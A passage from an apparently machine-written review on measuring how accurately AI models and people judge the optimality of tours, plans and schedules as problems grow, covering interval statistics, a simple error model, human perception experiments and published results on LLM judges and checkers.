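The formula is also unreliable for small tests. An evaluator that gets 20 of 20 pairs right would have an interval of zero width, as if its accuracy were certainly 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that such intervals are usually too narrow. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% in this example. Many cells with large gaps will have accuracies near 100%, so Wilson intervals make sense for those cells.

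Showing that accuracy falls as problems grow takes more pairs than measuring it at one size. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a test needs about 225 pairs in each of two cells if accuracy falls from 76% to 64%, and about 1,250 in each if it falls from 75% to 70%. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that does this calculation and adjusts for the number of comparisons. The adjustment matters because comparing every cell of a 16-cell grid with every other will produce some large differences by chance.

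### What else changes when a problem gets larger

Making an instance larger usually changes other things too. The description gets longer, there are more alternative solutions, and the costs may have more digits. If the extra cities go into the same square, the map gets more crowded and the legs get shorter. Any of these changes could lower accuracy.

Larger instances may also not be harder in the way the experimenter intended. Katz and colleagues describe a test with 7 to 20 blocks in which plans have at most ten actions. Such a plan can move at most five blocks, so the others stay in place. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) found that the rank correlation between the number of objects in a problem and the length of its optimal plan was 0.76 in Blocksworld and 0.54 in a delivery domain, though they could include only problems that a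 small search had solved. The experimenter should therefore report the optimal cost in each cell as well as the number of objects.

Bohnet and colleagues try to separate these effects. One of their problem sets has 12 towers and a single target block, and the towers grow from 8 to 1,000 blocks high. Another keeps the towers between five and eight blocks high while the number of target blocks grows from 4 to 220. The number of towers also grows in this second set, though, because each target block has its own tower. In a "Grand Challenge", everything grows together.

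The most important thing to control in a test of judgement is the gap between a tour's length and the optimal length. If the experimenter makes each suboptimal tour by adding one detour to an optimal tour, the extra length stays about the same as tours get longer, so the relative gap shrinks. If the experimenter spreads mistakes over the whole tour, the extra length grows and the relative gap stays about the same. The two methods can lead to opposite results.

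### An illustrative model of size and gap

The following calculation illustrates this, though it is not based on measurements of any evaluator. Suppose a judge compares two tours of n legs by estimating the length of each leg and adding up the estimates. The legs are all roughly the same length, which serves as the unit. Each estimate has a random error with standard deviation e, so e = 10% means a typical estimate is off by about a tenth of a leg.

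Independent errors partly cancel, so the error in one total has a standard deviation of e√n, not en. The difference between two totals has a standard deviation of e√(2n). With a relative gap of g, the true difference is gn. The judge picks the shorter tour unless the error in the difference outweighs gn, and the probability of picking correctly is

accuracy = Φ(gn / (e√(2n))) = Φ(g√n / (e√2))

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

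With e = 10%, the formula gives these accuracies:

| Cities | Gap fixed at 2% | Extra length fixed at half a leg |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76% | 76% |
| 50 | 84% | 69% |
| 100 | 92% | 64% |
| 200 | 98% | 60% |

The two columns start at the same point because 2% of 25 legs is half a leg. The judge estimates individual legs equally well at every problem size. Accuracy rises in the middle column because the true difference grows in proportion to n, while the error grows only with √n. Accuracy falls in the right-hand column because the difference stays the same while the error grows.

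A judge who compares only the legs that differ need not lose accuracy as the number of cities grows. If each tour has two legs that the other lacks, the judge estimates only four legs. If one tour is half a leg longer, accuracy is Φ(0.5 / (0.1 × √4)) = Φ(2.5), or 99%, with either 25 or 10,000 cities. The judge must first find the differing legs, which is easy on a drawing that overlays the two tours but laborious in two long lists.

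The experimenter should therefore vary size twice, once with the relative gap fixed and once with the extra cost fixed. For Blocksworld plans, the two series could look like this:

| Actions in the optimal plan | Costlier plan, gap fixed at 33% | Costlier plan, extra cost fixed at two actions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 8 (gap 33%) |
| 12 | 16 | 14 (gap 17%) |
| 24 | 32 | 26 (gap 8%) |
| 48 | 64 | 50 (gap 4%) |

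If accuracy rises in the first series and falls in the second, random addition errors are enough to explain the difference. If accuracy falls in both, something else is getting worse as problems grow.

The formula also works in reverse. Given a measured accuracy, it yields the error per leg that would produce it:

e = g√n / (√2 × Φ⁻¹(accuracy))

Suppose an evaluator scores 76% at a gap of 2% with both 25 and 100 cities. Its implied error per leg doubles from 10% to 20% as the number of cities grows, even though its accuracy stays the same.

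### What the model leaves out

Averaging over many legs reduces random error but not bias. Suppose the judge underestimates long legs, and the longer tour has more of them, so its estimated total is 3% too low relative to the other tour's. If the true gap is 2%, the longer tour seems 1% shorter. Accuracy is 36% with 25 cities and falls to 24% with 100, because random error is less likely to offset the bias when there are more legs.

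Errors may also be correlated, so that a judge who overestimates one leg of a tour overestimates the others too. In the extreme case, every leg of a tour has the same relative error, independent of the error in the other tour. The error in a tour's total then grows with n instead of √n, and accuracy at a gap of 2% is 56% at every size.

Some evidence suggests that errors in AI models are correlated. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested three models on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list or adding two numbers. They assume that small errors build up until they cross a threshold and cause a wrong answer. The variance of the accumulated error would grow in proportion to task length if the small errors were uncorrelated, but could grow with its square if they were correlated. Both versions of the model fitted the data about equally well, but Raju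 and Netrapalli prefer the second because its parameters are easier to interpret.

Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of plausible ways to go wrong. When q is 2, the chance of a fully correct answer to a task of length c is 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). If r were 0.0001, accuracy would be almost 100% at length 25 and 98% at length 50, but 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A test that stopped at length 50 would find almost no effect of length, so the test should cover a wide range of lengths.

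Language models can also make mistakes very different from a 10% error in one leg. When they add many terms, typical failures include counting a term twice and leaving one out, according to *Shattered Compositionality* (2026). Leaving out a leg of the longer tour reverses the verdict if that tour is longer by half a leg, but not if it is longer by two legs. In Bie and colleagues' study, models often shifted one number by a digit or more before adding, which can make the total far too large. GPT-5 also did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because of how it splits numbers into chunks, so distances should have the same number of digits at every problem size.

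Evaluators can also lose track of the blocks. To confirm that a plan works, they have to remember where every block is after each action, and one mistake can make the rest of the check wrong. Long inputs make it harder to find the right entry in a table of distances.

The model's most important omission is the case where an evaluator sees only one solution, because its judge always sees two and compares them. An evaluator who sees a single tour has to imagine better ones, and the number of possible tours grows far faster than the number of legs. The formula doesn't describe how this affects accuracy, so it should not be applied to judging whether a solution is optimal.

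### Failing to read or failing to judge

A low score on large instances might mean that the evaluator can't tell good solutions from bad, or only that it can't follow a long list. Katz and colleagues call this mixing of several skills in a single score "capability entanglement". Three controls help separate these skills.

One is to supply the costs. For a single tour, the experimenter can run the same instances with increasing amounts of help:

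| The evaluator receives | It still has to |
|---|---|
| The tour and the distances | Add up the legs and work out whether a shorter tour exists |
| The same, with the tour's length C | Work out whether a shorter tour exists |
| The same, with C and the optimal cost C* | Compare two numbers |

If supplying C removes most of the decline with size, the errors came mainly from reading and adding. If accuracy is still low with C but near 100% with C*, the evaluator can't tell what length is achievable. An evaluator who makes mistakes even with both numbers has probably misunderstood the question. For a pair of tours, supplying both lengths reveals which is shorter, so it only tests whether the evaluator understood the question.

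Another control is to ask the evaluator for the length of each tour and compare the answers with the true lengths. Wrong lengths point to errors in reading or arithmetic, while correct lengths followed by the wrong choice point to confusion about the task. This should be a separate run, because asking for lengths will lead an evaluator who might otherwise have judged by general impression to add up the legs.

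The experimenter can also rename the objects. Debnath and colleagues replaced the names of actions and facts in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless words, which leaves every optimal plan the same length. Qwen 2.5-72B produced valid plans for 67.5% of the problems with the original names and 40% with the new ones. The 95% intervals, 52% to 80% and 26% to 55%, overlap slightly, but comparing results problem by problem would be more sensitive because both conditions used the same problems. The study measured planning, not judging, but a similar fall in an evaluator's accuracy would show that the evaluator depends on familiar words.

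Katz and colleagues caution that meaningless or misleading names can confuse language models, so accuracy on renamed problems is a poor measure of ability on its own. The difference in accuracy between the original and renamed versions is more useful. Testing a version with other ordinary words, such as crates instead of blocks, also helps. For tours between real cities, replacing the names with letters shows whether the evaluator was relying on its knowledge of geography.

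### How the results might look

All the numbers in the next table are invented. They describe an evaluator that compares tours and may reason at length but can't run code. Each row covers 385 pairs. A pair has no verdict if an answer is missing in either order, and the last two columns exclude such pairs.

| Cities | Gap | Extra length in legs | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Changed with order | No verdict | Pairwise accuracy | Average extra cost |
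|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2% | 0.5 | 60% | 12% | 27% | 1% | 74% | 0.52% |
| 50 | 2% | 1 | 59% | 11% | 28% | 2% | 74% | 0.51% |
| 100 | 2% | 2 | 56% | 10% | 28% | 6% | 74% | 0.51% |
| 50 | 1% | 0.5 | 42% | 16% | 40% | 2% | 63% | 0.37% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 30% | 18% | 46% | 6% | 56% | 0.22% |

The implied error per leg rises from about 11% with 25 cities to 21% with 100, although the first three rows alone might suggest that size makes no difference. A judge with a constant error per leg would have improved as the tours grew. The last row implies an error of 22%, close to the 100-city figure, so both series indicate that the evaluator handles each leg less accurately in longer tours. The table can't show whether it misreads distances or adds them wrongly, but asking for the sums would help to settle that.

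With the extra length fixed at half a leg, accuracy falls from 74% to 56% as the number of cities grows. At 100 cities, the evaluator's choice changes in almost half the pairs when the order of the two tours is switched. The average extra cost also falls, from 0.52% to 0.22%, because half a leg is a smaller share of a tour with more legs, so a delivery company might reasonably ignore these mistakes.

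## How well people pick the shortest tour

Psychologists have tested how well people judge tours by showing them drawings with no distances given. People are good at drawing short tours quickly, but much less reliable at picking the shortest of several finished ones.

### Four tours on a screen

*Perceived optimality of competing solutions to the Euclidean travelling salesperson problem* (Kyritsis, Gulliver and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 120 people recruited by email and social media. Each person was to complete 50 trials, ten each with 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 cities. Each trial showed four tours of the same cities in a two-by-two grid, and the participant clicked on the one that looked shortest. The tours came from the nearest-neighbour method and three insertion methods, and their positions were random. The instructions asked people to be as quick as they could without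 choosing carelessly. About half the trials took less than seven seconds.

People picked the shortest tour 47% of the time (95% interval 43% to 51%). Guessing among the four tours would give 25%. The same ability would produce a higher score with only two tours. If people recognised the shortest tour in 29% of trials and guessed in the rest, they would score 47% with four tours and 65% with two. If they instead formed a rough impression of every tour and chose the one that looked best, they would score about 70% with two, assuming the three longer tours were equally long.

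The experiment doesn't settle whether accuracy falls as the number of cities grows. A conventional test found a small but statistically significant effect of size. A Bayesian test found the data only 1.19 times as likely if size matters as if it doesn't. A ratio so close to 1 is not evidence either way, though Kyritsis and colleagues conclude that size and success do not appear to be associated. They don't report the accuracy at each size or how much the four tours differed in length, so it is also unclear whether the tours differed more in length when there were more cities.

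The participants were unpaid and unsupervised, and some may not have tried very hard. Many trials also seem to be missing. If 120 people had completed 50 trials each, there would have been 6,000, but the statistics imply that the analysis included about 4,230.

The correct answer was the shortest of four heuristic tours. Nobody computed the optimal cost, and in many trials all four tours were probably suboptimal. The experiment therefore measured how well people compare tours by eye rather than how well they recognise an optimal one.

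### A model that seems to do twice as well

Kyritsis and colleagues contrast the 47% with a statistical model that, by their account, identifies the shortest tour 96% or 97% of the time. The model uses three features of the drawing: the area that the tour encloses, the number of crossings, and how much the legs vary in length. For each feature, it receives the difference between one tour and the average of the other three. They fitted the model to 80% of the data and tested it on the remaining 846 cases:

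| Model's verdict | Tour was the shortest | Tour was not the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 358 | 15 |
| Not the shortest | 35 | 438 |

Of the model's 373 "shortest" verdicts, 358 (96%) were right. Its overall accuracy was 94% (796 of 846).

More seriously, the model and the people seem to have done different tasks. Of the model's 846 cases, 393 (46%) were the shortest tour, which is almost exactly how often people chose correctly. If the model had judged all four tours in each trial, that share would have been 25%. The cases were therefore probably the tours that people had picked, one per trial, and the model had to say whether each pick was right. Always answering "not the shortest" would have scored 54% on that task, while guessing among four tours would have scored 25% on the people's task.

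The model's success still suggests that the drawings contained more information than people used. Unlike people, it had exact counts of crossings and areas estimated from thousands of random points. It may also have learned to recognise the style of farthest insertion, which tends to produce shorter tours than the other three methods.

The features explain people's choices much less well. Area, crossings and length together explained 14% of the variation in choices, and differences between people explained another 6%. Area alone explained only 4%, and adding the number of crossings raised this to 13%, although Kyritsis and colleagues call area the most important cue.

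### Crossings, area and indentations

The 47% looks low beside 66% and 91%, two figures that Kyritsis and colleagues take from earlier work. Neither figure measures how often people succeed at telling tours apart, but they treat both that way and combine them with their own data to get a revised estimate of 54%. That estimate should therefore be ignored.

*Heuristics for Comparing the Lengths of Completed E-TSP Tours* (MacGregor, 2017) reports two experiments on which features sway people when tours are almost equal in length. Two groups of 20 volunteers saw pairs of tours of the same 10 or 20 cities, with lengths within 2% of each other. MacGregor rotated one tour in each pair to disguise that the cities were the same. In the first experiment, people had ten seconds per pair.

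| Difference between the tours | Tour that people tended to judge shorter | Share of judgments for that tour |
|---|---|---|
| No crossings or at least one (first experiment) | No crossings | 66% |
| No crossings or exactly one | No crossings | 67% |
| No crossings or several | No crossings | 71% |
| One crossing or several | No clear tendency | 46% for one crossing |
| Enclosed area (first experiment) | Smaller area | 62% |
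| Enclosed area (repeat) | Smaller area | 66% |

MacGregor deliberately made nearly all the tours with crossings slightly shorter than their partners. People chose the tour without crossings 66% of the time, so they were usually wrong, and their accuracy on those pairs was only about a third. To check that people could see the differences in area, MacGregor also asked which tour enclosed the smaller area, and 91% of those answers were correct.

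These pairs help show what misleads people, but they are a poor measure of how well people judge length, because the two tours are nearly the same length. In the repeat of the area experiment, they differed by an average of 0.3%. By the formula in the previous section, a judge with a typical error of 10% per leg would get less than 55% of such pairs right for tours of 20 cities.

The two studies also disagree about area. MacGregor found that people take a smaller area as a sign of a shorter tour, while people in the online experiment favoured tours with larger areas. This may be because Kyritsis and colleagues left out regions created by crossings when they measured area. A small area in their data often meant that the tour crossed itself, which would have put people off regardless of its area.

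People tend to draw tours with fewer indentations, but they may not judge such tours to be shorter. An indentation is a place where a tour leaves the outer boundary of the cities to visit some in the interior before returning to the next boundary city. MacGregor (2012), in *Indentations and Starting Points in Traveling Sales Tour Problems*, gave 20 people sets of ten cities, some of which had two tours that were optimal or within 0.25% of the optimal length. When people drew one of these two tours, they drew the one with fewer indentations 68% of the time. The same people then looked at ten pairs of optimal tours and judged the one with fewer indentations to be shorter 55% of the time, which is not significantly different from 50%. With so few people, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 67%, so a fairly strong preference is still possible.

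### Whether better tours look better

In 1999 the psychologists Ormerod and Chronicle asked people to rate 30 tours of ten cities as good or poor figures. The tours ranged from optimal to 47% too long, and the closer a tour was to the optimum, the better its average rating. They also asked people to say whether a single tour was optimal. MacGregor, Chronicle and Ormerod later listed as an established finding that people can judge a tour's optimality after seeing it briefly. This finding conflicts less than it seems to with the result for four heuristic tours of 50 cities, because judging ten-city tours with gaps of up to 47% is much easier.

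Vickers, Lee and colleagues (2006) point out in *The aesthetic appeal of minimal structures* that the longer tours in the 1999 study may also have crossed themselves. They repeated the experiment with 162 tours of 25 cities, none with crossings. The tours were 0–5%, 10–15% or 20–25% longer than a benchmark tour that was probably optimal but not proven to be. People rated each tour's aesthetic appeal from 0 to 5. Before revising the paper, they concluded that average ratings depended mainly on how close a tour was to the benchmark. They disputed only the claim that tours also look better when fewer cities lie in the interior.

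In their published conclusions, Vickers and colleagues are more cautious about averages. They found consistent differences between people, who seemed to be divided over whether the most attractive figure encloses a given area with the shortest outline or the longest. Someone who likes long, intricate outlines might still be able to tell which tour is shorter, so a test of judgement should ask about length rather than beauty.

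Despite this problem, the average ratings suggest that at least some people can sense from a drawing how close a tour is to the best possible one, which the other experiments don't test. People saw one tour at a time, and the tours visited different sets of cities, so length alone was not a reliable guide.

### Drawing well and choosing badly

UC Irvine's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025), the abstract of a talk, reports that people draw tours within 10% of the shortest for up to 120 cities, and that drawing time grows only in proportion to the number of cities. It seems odd that people who draw tours this well choose the wrong tour more than half the time.

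The scoring may explain part of the puzzle. Drawing a tour 8% longer than the optimum counts as near-optimal, but picking one 1% longer than the best of four counts as wrong. The average extra length of the chosen tours would allow a fairer comparison, but Kyritsis and colleagues don't report it. They suggest that all four tours may have been too "underwhelming" for people to tell apart. If so, accuracy should rise steeply when one tour is optimal and the others are clearly longer.

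Participants may also have scored low because they chose too quickly. Four tours of 50 cities have 200 legs, and many participants chose within seven seconds, whereas someone drawing a tour has to attend to every city. *Perceptual or Analytical Processing?* (van Rooij, Schactman and colleagues, 2006) compared children aged 7 and 12 with adults and concluded that perception alone is enough to draw good tours, but that adults seem to improve on it by deliberate analysis. A choice made in seconds leaves little time for such analysis. If haste lowered the score, accuracy should improve with more time, payment, or two tours instead of four.

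However, people can make some quick comparisons among four displays. Dry and Fontaine (2014), in *Fast and Efficient Discrimination of Traveling Salesperson Problem Stimulus Difficulty*, showed people four sets of cities with no tours drawn and asked which they would prefer to solve. The easier a set was to solve, the more often people chose it. So the number of displays is probably not the only thing that makes it hard to pick the shortest tour, although bare dots are less cluttered than finished tours.

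Alternatively, drawing a short tour may never require comparing the lengths of whole tours. According to Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes in solving Euclidean and non-metric traveling salesperson problems*, people group the cities into clusters and then refine a rough overall route. Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006), in *Optimizing and “Pessimizing”*, found that people are significantly worse at finding long tours than short ones. People were also worse at finding long tours than a simple program that always goes to the farthest city. A general sense of length ought to help with both tasks, so people's ability looks more like a specific skill for producing short routes. If that skill is separate from judging, people who draw better tours should be no better at choosing the shortest tour, and extra time should help only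 if they use it to measure the tours.

Carruthers, Stege and Masson (2018), in *The Role of the Goal in Solving Hard Computational Problems*, suggest instead that because people can't check that a solution is the best possible, they may replace that goal with one they can check. For tours, MacGregor suggests that the substitute might be a valid tour with no crossings. If so, people should do well when only one tour has no crossings, and little better than guessing when none of the tours has any. The finding that several crossings look no worse than one fits this account. However, in the ratings that Vickers and colleagues collected, shorter tours scored better on average even though none of the tours had crossings, so avoiding crossings is unlikely to be people's only standard.

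One experiment could test most of these predictions. The same people would first draw tours of some cities and later choose between the proven optimal tour and a longer one without crossings. The difference in length between the two tours would vary, as would the time limit. Measuring how much longer the drawn and chosen tours are than the optimal one would put drawing and choosing on the same scale.

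### Comparing people with AI models

The 47% is a reasonable baseline for an AI model that sees the same four pictures and has to answer without measuring them. A model that receives a table of distances only has to add up the legs, so the fair comparison is with people who have the same table, a calculator and enough time. If the model can run code, the fair comparison is with people who can write a short program.

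Human results may be more informative when the evaluator must judge whether a single tour is optimal, because adding up its length doesn't show whether a shorter tour exists. A visual sense of what a good tour looks like could give people an advantage over a model that sees only numbers. People could also draw their own tour and compare its length with that of the given one. Someone who always draws tours within 10% of the optimum would detect every tour that is more than 10% too long, but might miss those that are closer to optimal.

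## How AI evaluators have judged plans, tours and schedules

No published study seems to have asked AI models to rank valid solutions against a proven optimum over a range of problem sizes, so nobody yet knows how their pairwise accuracy changes as plans, tours or schedules grow. The closest experiments each lack part of such a test. In one, language models scored tours by their cost, but the experimenters measured only how well a search performed using those scores. In most of the others, the model judged whether an answer was right or wrong, which for a plan means whether it was valid.

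### Scoring tours of ten cities

The closest experiment on tours is in *Lyria* (Tang, Nuamah and Belle, 2025). Lyria is a search program in which a language model proposes solutions and a scorer rates them. It starts with 30 solutions and runs for 15 rounds. In each round it picks solutions, favouring those with high scores, and combines or alters them, mostly by asking the language model to do so. The test problems were Sudoku puzzles, tours of ten cities, and graph colouring, in which any two linked points of a network must get different colours. The experimenters found the optimal cost of each tour problem by listing every tour.

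A tour that visits every city gets the score

score = 100 × (1 − gap / 3)

where any gap above 300% counts as 300%. An optimal tour scores 100, and one that is 30% too long scores 90.

Normally an exact program calculates this score, which measures how far a solution is above the optimum. In one experiment, Tang, Nuamah and Belle used a language model instead. The model received one tour at a time, along with the table of distances and the formula, but not the optimal cost. It had to add up the legs, estimate how short the best tour could be, and work out the score.

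The search's solutions scored an average of 84 with the exact scorer, 51 with Qwen2.5-7B as the scorer, and 50 with GPT-4o mini. In all three cases, the solutions were proposed by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The experiment used only ten problems, and each average combines three kinds of problem, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss came from tours.

The loss was still very large. On a larger set, with 50 problems of each kind, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44 with a single attempt and 76 when an exact program picked the best of 345 attempts. So 15 rounds of search guided by a language model's scores ended up not far above a single attempt, and well below making many attempts and picking the best with an exact program.

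Fairly small errors can do a lot of harm in this set-up, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the scores themselves were nearly worthless. One reason is the scale, on which a tour that is 5% too long should score 98.3 and one that is 10% too long should score 96.7. If the scorer's errors had a standard deviation of 5 points, it would put these two tours in the right order only 59% of the time. In the extreme case, a judge that gives everything the same score can't rank anything. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves the equivalent point for training, where if a judge's score is constant, the other part of the reward alone determines how a model's attempts are ranked.

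Lyria's design also magnifies the effect of overestimates. The search stops as soon as any solution scores 100. If the scorer gave a false 100 to one suboptimal solution in a hundred, the search would have a 26% chance of stopping before its first round of improvements. At the start of each round, the program also replaces the 18 lowest-scoring solutions with the highest-scoring ones from all earlier rounds, so it keeps reintroducing a tour that once got too high a score.

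The scoring question was also harder than the search required, because tours of the same cities can be ranked by length alone. The model sees each tour separately and may guess a different optimal cost each time. Suppose it correctly adds up a tour of length 330 and guesses an optimum of 300, which gives a score of 96.7. If it then correctly adds up a tour of length 345 and guesses an optimum of 320, the score is 97.4, so the longer tour ranks higher even though the model added correctly both times. Asking only for the length would have avoided this problem, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether these models could have compared two tours directly.

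### Colourings with too many colours

Stechly and colleagues included graph colouring in their 2024 tests of self-criticism. The study was about validity, meaning whether all linked points had different colours, but it also showed GPT-4 valid colourings that were costlier than necessary. The cost of a colouring can be taken as the number of colours it uses, and the researchers had calculated the minimum for each of their 100 graphs. They showed GPT-4 five colourings of each graph: an optimal one, a valid one with too many colours, an optimal one with one error added, a random one, and GPT-4's own attempt.

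The prompt stated the optimal number of colours, so GPT-4 only had to count the colours used and compare the two numbers to catch a colouring with too many. Being given the optimal number corresponds to the easiest of the three levels of help described earlier for judging a single tour.

GPT-4 rejected almost every colouring, accepting only 5 of the 118 correct ones (4.2%) and 6.5% of the incorrect ones. Its explanations suggest that the extra colours had little to do with its verdicts. It objected to a link that did not exist in 65 of the 100 colourings with too many colours and in 72 of the 100 optimal colourings.

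The wording of the question may have encouraged GPT-4 to reject correct colourings. Stechly and colleagues asked it to name the linked points that shared a colour if the colouring was wrong, which invites a search for clashes. When they asked it to reason step by step first, it rejected 60% of the correct colourings instead of 96%, which is still too many for its rejections to be very useful. Someone who looked only at the colourings with too many colours would have seen GPT-4 reject most of them and might have concluded that it was good at noticing excess cost.

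### An improvement that cost more

Companies increasingly use language models to turn a written business problem into a program that an optimisation solver can run. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds two checks to this process. One compares the structure of the program with the original description. In the other, one language model puts the solver's numerical answer into words and a second looks for logical or mathematical errors in that account. In one example, the solver's answer has two closed warehouses supplying customers. The second model spots the contradiction, which means that the program lacks a rule that only open warehouses can supply customers.

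An error like that is visible in the answer itself. But when a checker objects that a better answer exists, it also needs to be right about the alternative. In *ORSMT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a case where Opt-Verifier, which they had rebuilt to compare with their own method, was wrong about the alternative. The problem was to assign five construction companies to five stores, one each, at the lowest total cost.

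| | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 | Company 4 | Company 5 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's answer | Store 3, cost 7 | Store 2, cost 9 | Store 1, cost 6 | Store 4, cost 6 | Store 5, cost 6 | 34 |
| Checker's alternative | Store 1, cost 4 | Store 2, cost 9 | Store 3, cost 12 | Store 4, cost 6 | Store 5, cost 6 | 37 |

The checker rejected the solver's answer, which had a total cost of 34, and proposed an alternative that it said also totaled 34. The five costs it listed for the alternative add up to 37.

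The two assignments differ only in how they assign stores 1 and 3 to companies 1 and 3. Giving store 1 to company 1 lowers that company's cost from 7 to 4, but company 3 must then take store 3, which raises its cost from 6 to 12. To compare the two assignments, an evaluator needed only to add 7 + 6 and 4 + 12.

The label in this case is certain because Zhang and colleagues used an SMT solver to prove that no assignment obeys every rule and costs less than 34. An SMT solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once.

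The checker made five calls to a language model and took 44 seconds to reach its verdict. Adding five numbers would have shown that the verdict was wrong. A system that acted on the verdict alone would have sent an optimal answer back for revision.

### How often the checker rejects good answers

Liu and colleagues report that the precision of their solution check, meaning the share of rejected programs that were faulty, falls from 93% on easy problems to 91% on medium ones and 86% on hard ones. At first this looks like the decline with difficulty that a test of evaluators is meant to detect.

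The test's design makes this reading doubtful. Each level had ten problems, with a correct program for each and nine faulty versions made by deleting or rewriting some of that program's variables and constraints. GPT-4o mini judged the solutions these programs produced. Since 90 of the 100 programs at each level were faulty, a checker that rejected all 100 would have had a precision of 90%. GPT-4o mini's precision on hard problems was lower than that. On easy problems, its precision was 93%, so if it caught 80 of the 90 faulty programs, it also rejected about six of the ten correct ones.

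It is unclear whether the figures are precision or accuracy, because Liu and colleagues use both terms for them. A precision of 86% would mean the checker missed more than a quarter of the faulty programs, which fits poorly with their statement that it caught a high share of them. But a checker could also reach 90% accuracy by rejecting every program. Each level had only ten correct programs, so a handful of verdicts could also account for the differences between levels.

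Another test used errors that language models had made themselves. The solution check caught 95% of the errors in variables, 94% of those in the objective, 79% of those in constraints and 72% of those in the numbers. These errors in the program affect the cost of the answer in different ways. If the program lacks one of the problem's rules, the solver may return an answer that breaks that rule, while an extra rule may exclude cheaper answers and lead the solver to return a valid one that costs too much.

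Unnecessary restrictions seem common. Zhang and colleagues fully compared the written mathematics with the program in 951 cases. The program added a restriction in 546 cases and left one out in 415, and some cases had both problems. Checkers of this kind therefore probably see a fair number of valid but suboptimal solutions in ordinary use. Neither study reports how often the checkers detect such solutions.

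The comparison in *ORSMT* shows roughly how often the rebuilt checker rejects optimal solutions. The mathematics and the program matched exactly in 7,867 cases, and the solution check rejected 7,001 of these. Not all of those rejections were mistakes, because the mathematics and the program can share an error. But the answer was correct in 4,588 of the cases, so at most 3,279 rejections can have been justified. The checker must therefore have rejected at least 3,722 of the 4,588 correct answers, or 81%. Zhang and colleagues' version may be weaker than the original, but a high rate of false alarms would also fit the original's figures.

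### Judging whether a plan works

The evidence on plans is about validity. Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 Blocksworld plans, of which 155 were valid. It accepted 18.6% of the invalid plans and rejected 15.5% of the valid ones, so it could tell the two apart reasonably well. Its overall accuracy was 71.8%, which looks poor because rejecting every plan would have been right 69% of the time. However, the two error rates imply only 88 wrong verdicts, while an accuracy of 71.8% implies 141. Perhaps the other 53 answers contained no clear verdict.

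Asking GPT-4 to reason first raised its accuracy to 77.6% and made it stricter. It then accepted only 7.5% of the invalid plans but rejected 23.9% of the valid ones.

Stechly and colleagues also measured what happens when a model acts on its own verdicts. GPT-4 proposed an answer, judged it, and tried again if it thought the answer was wrong, for up to 15 rounds. In a comparison run, an exact checker judged the answers instead and identified the first error. The table shows how many of 100 problems ended with a correct answer. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24.

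| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks its own answers | An exact program checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 |
| Blocksworld with meaningless names | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 |

Self-checking helped only in ordinary Blocksworld, where GPT-4 accepted most of the valid plans. When the names were meaningless, it rejected 97% of valid plans, so it discarded the few correct answers it had found. The exact checker helped in every task, but its explanations mattered little. GPT-4 solved 72 Blocksworld problems when it answered each one up to 25 times without feedback and the program kept the first valid plan.

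GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct answer after calculating its value correctly. When it judged 1,000 correct answers to Game of 24, it calculated a value of 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%.

GPT-4 is a poor guide to what current models can do. In *OSWorld-Pro*, more reasoning clearly improved a recent model's judgments of other agents' work, and even small open models can now easily spot the removable actions in ACPBench's questions. *Agent Planning Benchmark* compared five recent models' judgments of agents' plans with 720 human judgments. When the judges had reference answers, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the human labels most often, and the open model Qwen3.5 came within 3 percentage points of it. Another open model, Qwen3-VL, did much worse, so a recent model isn't necessarily a good judge. Removing the reference answers made a bigger difference than switching from Gemini 3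 Pro to Qwen3.5.

### Judging answers in pairs

AI evaluators that see one answer at a time can be too strict or too lenient. GPT-4 was far too strict about colourings, and the rebuilt Opt-Verifier was too strict about solutions. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) reports a language model that was too lenient when judging programs for about 60 programming-contest problems. Hidden tests determined which programs were correct. When the model saw the programs one at a time, it accepted 96.4% of the correct ones but rejected only 62.2% of the wrong ones.

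The same model then compared 500 pairs of programs, each with one correct and one wrong, and picked the correct one 86.2% of the time. When it judged each program separately, it was right about both in 59.2% of the pairs. These figures overstate the advantage of the pairwise method, because guessing would pick the correct program 50% of the time but get both verdicts right only 25% of the time. A fairer comparison uses the separate verdicts to choose between the programs, with a coin toss when both get the same verdict. The model accepted both programs in about 37% of the pairs and rejected both in about 3%. The coin toss would pick the correct program in half of these pairs, bringing the total for separate verdicts to about 79%.

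Comparing the programs directly was therefore better by about 7 percentage points, not 27. The improvement is still useful, and probably arises because a lenient judge that would accept both programs can often tell which is better when it has to choose. The same should be true of tours and plans, at least when the evaluator can't calculate the costs. But a judge could find the fault in a wrong program by reading it, and a tour that is 5% too long has no such fault to find.

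### How accurate a judge must be to help a search

Whether an imperfect judge is worth using depends on what happens after its verdict. Take the simplest case, where a system revises every answer that the judge rejects. Let a be the share of answers that are right to begin with, f the share of right answers that the judge rejects, r the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and s the chance that a revised answer is right. The judge repairs (1 − a) × r × s of the answers and spoils a × f × (1 − s) of them, so it helps if

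(1 − a) × r × s > a × f × (1 − s)

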